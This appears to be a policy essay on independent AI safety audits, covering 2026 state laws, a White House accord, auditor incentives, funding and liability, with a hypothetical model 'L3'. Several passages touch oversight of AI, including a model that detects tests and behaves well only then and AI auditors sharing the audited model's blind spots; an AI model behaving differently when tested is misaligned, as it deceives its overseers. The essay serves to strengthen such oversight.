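Developers may also make auditors read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. Such restrictions may be reasonable for model weights or research on biological weapons. But without notes or copies, an auditor can't keep proper working papers, which the PCAOB's inspectors read when they check a financial audit.

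### An opinion on compliance

The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, not on whether its models are safe. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

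Suppose Larkfield's framework forbids the release of any model that gives usable help in more than 5% of its tests on biological weapons. If L3 scores 8%, Larkfield can't release it under that rule, but it could raise the threshold to 10%, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and release L3. The act requires a justification but sets no standard for it, so the auditor could still find that Larkfield had complied. A customer who read "substantially complied" as "safe" would be treating the report as a comfort document.

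Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of the whole section arguably has to cover whether the developer's safety claims are true. If Larkfield has told the public that L3 can't help anyone make a weapon, the auditor would need to look at the evidence for that. However, the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might check only that Larkfield had some basis for the claim.

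The audit does not cover the rules in Sections 15 and 20, which require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and forbid them from punishing whistleblowers. In principle, a developer could break both rules and still get a favourable audit report.

The act also leaves "substantially" undefined, which raises the problem in ISAE 3000's example of an organisation that obeys nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth. The auditor must describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements, which gives readers some help. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to make the framework work. Readers may learn more from this assessment than from the conclusion, since a good framework is of little use if nobody can stop a release.

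### Publication and penalties in Illinois

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. But the developer decides what to redact, and the act gives the auditor no right to object in public. METR, by contrast, was able to tell readers that it disagreed with one of Anthropic's redactions.

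The act gives state officials a routine right only to the redacted report. It exempts any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some of these documents, perhaps during an investigation. Developers pay fees to cover the state's cost of running the act, but no part of the state government is responsible for inspecting the auditors.

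Only developers face penalties. A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. Penalizing developers for violating their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks that commit them to less.

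An auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it creates no private right to sue. A person who relied on a false report might still sue the auditor for negligence or fraud under other laws, but would face the same obstacles as investors who sue financial auditors.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). "State law" presumably means California law, so a firm that audits a San Francisco company for compliance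 with Illinois law might not have to register.

To register, an auditor pays a fee, describes its services and lists the standards it uses, but it doesn't have to pass an exam. It must then put its registration number on all its advertising for these audits. The state's website must explain that registration is not an endorsement, but the law doesn't require that warning in the advertising. Some customers will probably see an official number and assume that the state has checked the auditor's competence.

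The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The law expressly allows reasonable fees from the client.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.
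- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

Earlier drafts also would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Lawmakers dropped that rule, so an auditor can start negotiating a job with the client the day after the work ends. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires financial auditors to wait one year before taking some jobs with a client.

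The best provision may be the duty to state limitations. The auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If Larkfield refused to let the auditor test the version of L3 without safety filters, the report would have to disclose this. But the auditor gives the report to Larkfield, which already knows what it withheld. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so Larkfield's customers will learn of the refusal only if Larkfield shows them the full report.

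The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own rules and their report addresses the required subject matter. If the state's Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, an established disciplinary body without much experience of AI.

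The agency can investigate other auditors after a complaint, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, which would help an investigator. But New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on complaints. Complaints about AI audits could be especially rare, since most outsiders will never see the reports. The most likely source of complaints is the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

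### What survived of SB 813

Descriptions of California's second law vary because lawmakers rewrote it several times. According to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have let private bodies certify AI models and made a certificate a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Lawmakers then replaced the certification plan with a state commission on AI standards. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version that would have had the commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for more advanced safety.

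The final law has no commission and no legal shield. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their findings or keep poor records.

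The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so nobody has to hire one of these organisations. A developer sued over harm from its AI can still point to an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the court may treat this only as relevant evidence. This is better than the early draft, under which a certificate would have protected developers from lawsuits. Developers would then have had much more to gain from a lenient auditor, and injured people would have borne the losses from its mistakes.

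### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
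2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord sets a better test for auditors than Illinois law does, because a company can follow its own framework while its controls fail. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

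The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

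Unlike the audit committee of a listed company, the new board committees have no announced role in hiring the auditor or setting its pay.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) puts more emphasis on testing the models themselves. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

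In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California committee's summary, a federal centre would license auditors, review their findings and suspend those that broke the rules. Large developers would hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it access to staff as well as records. The auditor would assess both whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The developer would still choose its auditor, but the auditor would also have to satisfy the centre to keep its licence.

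Congress hasn't passed that draft or any of the proposals that came after it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) lists three major ones, including a revised bill from Trahan and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### The safeguards compared

Illinois, California and the White House accord all let the company choose and pay its auditor, and none requires rotation:

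| Safeguard | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Client may pay | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Rotation | None | None | None announced |
| Auditor liability | No penalties or new right to sue | Loss of registration or designation | None announced |
| Inspection of auditors | None | Investigation after a complaint | None announced |
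| Access | "Reasonably necessary" materials | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | No terms announced |
| Publication | Redacted report and summary | Not required for audit reports | None announced |

The new rules largely leave out public inspection and auditor liability, the safeguards best supported by evidence from financial auditing. California's investigations after complaints come closest to inspection, but they are much weaker than the PCAOB's routine checks.

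### Are audit laws premature?

Business groups argue that lawmakers are legislating before the AI auditing profession exists. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations opposed AB 1405 in a letter that the California committee quotes. They called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. They said auditors should be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence.

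The Chamber also opposed the commission in the July version of SB 813 unless lawmakers changed the plan. It doubted that seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, and noted that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet worried that states would write conflicting standards, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own frameworks.

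Supporters accept much of this description but draw the opposite conclusion. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that their absence would become harder to defend as systems grew more capable. It saw the two California bills as a way to create those standards. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2024, it wanted to develop outside testing gradually by trying out prototypes, but by June 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory tests and for the power to block unsafe models.

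The business groups are right that AI auditing is short of staff and settled criteria. Without good criteria, an auditor may produce a confident report that means very little. That is a good reason to limit what early reports may conclude, but a weaker reason to delay the audits, because few firms will train auditors if nobody is required to buy audits. California lawmakers had already cut audit requirements from several earlier bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. Illinois gave developers and auditors almost 18 months to prepare.

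Professional standards also wouldn't be enough by themselves. In Gujarat, pollution auditors paid by their clients were certified and had clear limits to measure against, yet many of their readings were false. Making auditors liable for negligence, as the trade groups demand, would address that problem more directly than certification does, but neither Illinois nor California included such liability in its new laws.

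## Which safeguards would work for AI safety audits

AI audits differ from company audits in ways that help some safeguards and defeat others. Thousands of companies are listed in the United States, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Auditors are scarce too. At an event for congressional staff described in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Miles Brundage said that the PCAOB's 800 or so employees probably outnumber everyone who works in AI assurance. (Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI.)

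The criteria for AI audits are still unsettled. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". AI models also change after the audit, so a correct report can soon go out of date.

Incorrect AI audit reports are also harder to expose than incorrect financial ones. AI developers have no routine equivalent of a financial restatement, and a dangerous weakness may stay hidden until someone exploits it. The harm could then far exceed what the auditor can pay. Illinois's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, 100 times the wealth of an audit firm with $10 million.

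### What would keep an AI auditor honest

In the earlier base example, the auditor had a 5% chance of being caught hiding a problem and a 50% chance of dismissal for reporting it, so honesty paid only if the loss if caught exceeded $12.3 million. Several safeguards would lower that figure:

| Safeguard | What changes | Loss if caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $12.3 million |
| Fixed term | Three years of surplus remain instead of ten | $5.0 million |
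| Back-checks or inspection | The chance of being caught is 20% | $3.1 million |
| Fixed term with back-checks or inspection | Both | $1.2 million |
| Appointment by someone else | The client can't dismiss the auditor | Zero |

An AI auditor may need these safeguards more than an accountant does. A large accounting firm that protects one client risks losing hundreds of others, but an auditor of all five frontier labs risks losing only four. If each client is worth the same and all four would leave after a scandal, the chance of being caught must exceed 12.5% to keep this auditor honest. If only two would leave, it must exceed 25%. All four might stay, since a developer has little reason to avoid a lenient auditor as long as customers and regulators still accept its reports.

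Developers can also punish an assessor without dismissing it, by refusing it access to the next model. Some assessors could bear this better than others. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research said losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood.

The calculation also depends on the auditor recognising the problem. An unconsciously biased auditor may never do so, especially where unsettled criteria leave a lot of room for judgment.

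Brundage et al. suggest two remedies that should help reduce bias. Auditors could fix their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and researchers could test whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Anthropic once counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and a rule for missing answers written before the survey could have prevented that.

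Lack of skill is harder to fix. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. Changing who pays auditors won't increase the number of people with these skills, although reliable funding might persuade some of them to become auditors.

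### Other ways to pay for audits

A law could randomly assign auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from a central pool, as the Gujarat experiment did for factories, but none of the 2026 laws does this. Random assignment also requires several qualified firms with no ties to the developer, and there may not be enough yet.

Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for an audit only at their two highest assurance levels, which are not yet feasible. They still want progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire their own auditors by the same date.

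A levy on developers is the closest option to Gujarat's pool. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. It estimates each company's payment at $10–50 million. A moderate (AAL-2) audit costs perhaps $1 million or more, so even $10 million would leave plenty for checking the auditor's work.

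The main objection to the fund is that its money still comes from the developers. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help set it up, with an independent nonprofit running it. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats outside assessments as a supplement to companies' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying, and the fund would face the same pressure as an auditor paid by its client. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would avoid this.

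A regulator could instead employ the assessors itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five labs to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private profession. It also identifies the main weakness, which is that an understaffed agency would delay few releases. Under the proposal it analysed, a federal agency would have to test each model before release, but developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Political support can also disappear quickly, as the PCAOB's recent budget cuts and change of leadership show.

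The third option is compulsory liability insurance. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes it so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. This is an advantage over an auditor who gets the same fee either way, but an insurer loses only up to the limit of its policy.

Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and its insurance policy pays up to $500 million. A $1 million audit that halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $5 million but the insurer's expected payout by only $250,000, so the insurer would not buy it. The insurer would have more reason to pay for audits aimed at frequent, smaller claims.

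Insurers also know too little about AI to price its risks well. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify their customers' security.

A government insurance scheme could cover larger losses. Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay a government agency a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk, and recommends tying the fee to effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model. But if the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one for the same compute, so the agency would still need audits to tell them apart.

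A compulsory levy looks best for now, because it doesn't require anyone to price a catastrophe and can fund either private or government assessors. Brundage et al. don't recommend any payment model yet, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

The developer may still control the audit, whoever pays for it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2025), points out that independence also depends on whether the company decides which systems the assessor examines, what it may ask and which findings it may publish. An auditor chosen by lot could still miss the version of L3 without safety filters if Larkfield provided only the public version.

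### Should auditors compete?

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* instead proposes a market in which government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, which decide how to test whether developers meet those goals. Developers could volunteer for certification, and a state could give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that lost its independence from the industry would lose its licence. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competition between verifiers will produce a "race to the top". Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them.

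Competition will favour strict verifiers only if customers can recognise them and want them. Shea Brown, whose firm does AI audits, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". American audit offices that gave more adverse opinions on companies' controls grew more slowly afterwards, so competition there seems to have rewarded leniency. Legal protection for certified developers, as proposed in the early draft of SB 813, would strengthen that effect.

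CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change what employers do.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, supports a different division of labour, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the claims. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because lawmakers don't have to guess which practices will still make sense in two years. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

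Under this approach, as in Illinois, companies write the criteria and can make them easy to meet. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes the same criticism of New York's similar law.

Fathom's plan handles this better because government sets the goals. A state could keep that arrangement but assign licensed verifiers at random instead of letting developers choose them. The verifiers could then compete on accuracy, as Gujarat's auditors did when back-checks determined their pay.

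### Checking the auditors' work

A second auditor can repeat many AI tests to check the first auditor's results as easily as with pollution readings from Gujarat's chimneys, provided the developer keeps an exact copy of the model, including its filters and settings.

The answers will still vary a little. Suppose L3's version without filters gives usable help with 2% of requests about biological weapons. In a test of 1,000 requests, an honest auditor would usually find between 11 and 29 usable answers. If the auditor reported 15 and the back-check found 25, chance could easily explain the difference. If the auditor reported none, the probability of that by chance would be about two in a billion.

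Both teams also need to keep their tests secret so the developer can't train the model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Google and AVERI, the auditing organisation that Brundage founded, in which Google could not see the test prompts. The pilot shows that a developer can give an outsider useful access without learning what the outsider is testing.

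A back-check in which a second team repeats the auditor's requests can show that the auditor reported the results honestly, but it will also repeat any flaw in the test. If L3 detects that the requests are a test and behaves well, both teams will get the same misleading result. The second team should therefore write some requests of its own.

Repeating tests can't check every judgment, so an inspector also needs to read the auditor's files and question its staff. Inspection improved company audits when inspectors were independent and willing to criticise large firms. AI auditing still has no inspectors. It would need far fewer than accounting does, because a small office could review every audit of five developers each year. Auditors would know an inspection was coming, but not which parts of their work it would cover.

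Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. Its inspectors could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first, which goes further than the PCAOB's review of working papers. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members to prevent capture by any one government. No single regulator could then replace almost the whole board, as the SEC did at the PCAOB.

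Inspectors also need auditors' working papers, but developers in Illinois can prevent auditors from keeping them. A better rule would require the papers to be stored in a secure room where the developer can't alter them.

Accreditation is easier to introduce than inspection but is a weaker check. An accreditor can confirm that a firm has trained staff and sensible procedures, but Gujarat's certified auditors still filed false readings. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article on the White House accord, asks who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so could gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

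### Making auditors liable

Liability seems to make accountants warn more often, but it works only if the auditor has enough to lose. An AI auditor with $10 million can't lose the $12.3 million needed in the base example. If inspection raised the chance of being caught to 20%, the auditor would need only $3.1 million at risk, so inspection would make liability more useful for small firms.

That money has to be the auditor's own, because full insurance would weaken the deterrent. Brown told Fathom that AI auditors also need specialised insurance, which suggests general policies don't fit the work well.

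The penalty should also apply to careless work even when no disaster follows. A weak audit of a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years, but an inspector could find within months that the auditor never ran the tests it reported. Lawmakers could let the inspecting body fine the auditor then and leave claims for harm to the courts.

Brundage and colleagues worry that too much liability would drive auditors away from the riskiest systems, where they are most useful. An auditor might also fear being sued by a developer whose share price fell after an honest report. They favour a limited "safe harbour" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the developer and the auditor free of responsibility.

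Protecting auditors from lawsuits by the developer is easy to justify, because otherwise the developer could sue them for a candid report. Protecting them from claims by readers is riskier while best practice is so unsettled, because an auditor could follow a weak standard exactly, miss an obvious danger and owe no damages. Lawmakers could cap damages for honest mistakes at an amount the auditor can pay, and remove the cap for auditors who knowingly hide a problem.

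### Rotation, side work and job offers

Mandatory rotation works only if enough competent firms can take over, and AI auditing has too few. A new auditor would also have to learn how the developer trains and protects its models. In Italy, audits were weaker in a new firm's first three years. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating assessors after a set period. A single non-renewable term, perhaps of five years, would be safer for now than frequent changes, as long as only a regulator could end it early. The auditor could change its lead assessor sooner, since that doesn't require another firm.

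Limits on consulting are easier to apply than limits on how much an auditor depends on one client. The evidence that consulting harms audits is mixed, but the public gains little from letting an AI auditor advise a developer on controls it will later assess. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as too much to earn from one client. An auditor that earned the same amount from each of the five frontier labs and had no other clients would get 20% of its fees from each. It would have to find clients outside frontier AI, or regulators would have to set a higher limit.

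A levy would do nothing about job offers, which could matter more than fees. Suppose an assessor earns $200,000 a year and a developer offers four times as much. The extra $600,000 a year is three times the $200,000 surplus that the assessor's whole firm earns from the client in the base example.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. California bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client, but only until the audit ends. A waiting period would stop them from taking one immediately afterwards.

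A total ban on people with ties to developers would exclude much of the field. Even the Carnegie report lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and another now at OpenAI. Brundage's group suggests a reasonable compromise in which former employees could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it, and lead auditors could not own a direct stake in the company.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also objects that many evaluators share funders and a background in effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators over the same ties. A donor who owns part of a developer has a clear conflict of interest, which evaluators should disclose. Shared beliefs are a different problem, because people who fear an AI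 catastrophe have little reason to understate that risk but may pay less attention to other harms.

### Auditing a model with its own relatives

Auditors of AI systems increasingly use AI, for example to write test requests or search through logs. If their tools are built on the model they are auditing, the tools may share its blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyses this problem with a method that engineers use for backup systems that fail together.

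Suppose an AI agent misses 10% of faults, and so does the tool that audits it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of faults. Now suppose that 90% of the tool's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the agent. Then both miss about 9% of faults, and the audit catches only about one in ten of the faults that the agent missed.

Adding more tools of the same kind hardly helps. If *n* tools have a correlation of *r* between their mistakes, they are worth this many independent opinions:

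independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that level, even 1,000 judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes. Using models from different companies therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

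The same paper also models two audits of an agent that checks invoices. In the first, an outside firm uses the same model family as the agent. In the second, the company's own audit team uses different models and ordinary rule-based software. On the type of fault each handles worst, the outside firm catches and reports 8.9% of the faults the agent missed, and the internal team 51.6%. The internal team does better even though the paper assumes it reports only 60% of what it catches, compared with 90% for the outside firm.

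These percentages come from assumptions rather than measurements, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as real detection rates. Under a less favourable assumption about the different models, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%. The calculation also excludes any testing by people, but it is still a good reason to make auditors disclose which models they used and to have people or ordinary software repeat the most important checks.

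A frontier auditor can't easily solve the problem by switching to a rival developer's model, because that would send one developer's secrets to another. It may have to run an openly available model on its own computers, even if that model is less capable.

### Writing a report that is hard to misread

Longer reports have done little to correct what readers expect from company audits. But clear wording costs little, and AI reports have plenty of room for improvement. Larkfield might publish this:

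> "Independent experts have assessed Larkfield's models and confirmed that they meet rigorous safety standards."

A customer can't tell which models the experts tested, what they were allowed to see or when their conclusion stops being true. An auditor could write this instead:

> "In our opinion, the 4 March public version of L3 met Standard X's limit on help with biological weapons, which is one usable answer per 1,000 requests. We wrote 3,000 requests that Larkfield did not see, and sent them to this version between 10 and 28 March. It gave no usable answers. The version without safety filters gave 60. An AI model from another family graded every answer, and two biologists checked 500 of them. Larkfield gave us access to both versions and to its own test results. It refused to show us its training records or let us interview staff. We relied on its written statement that it had not trained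 L3 to recognise tests. We did not assess cyberattacks, the security of the model's weights or any other Larkfield model. We give no opinion on whether the version without filters is safe to share. A public audit fund chose and paid us. This opinion expires on 30 June, or earlier if Larkfield changes L3, its filters or the tools it can use."

With no usable answers in 3,000 requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate for requests like these is below one in 1,000. If there had been even one usable answer, the auditor would have needed a larger test to support that conclusion.

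Larkfield could still leave the report on its website after it expires. To prevent this from misleading anyone, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public website showing each company's recent audit conclusions and update it whenever something important changes.
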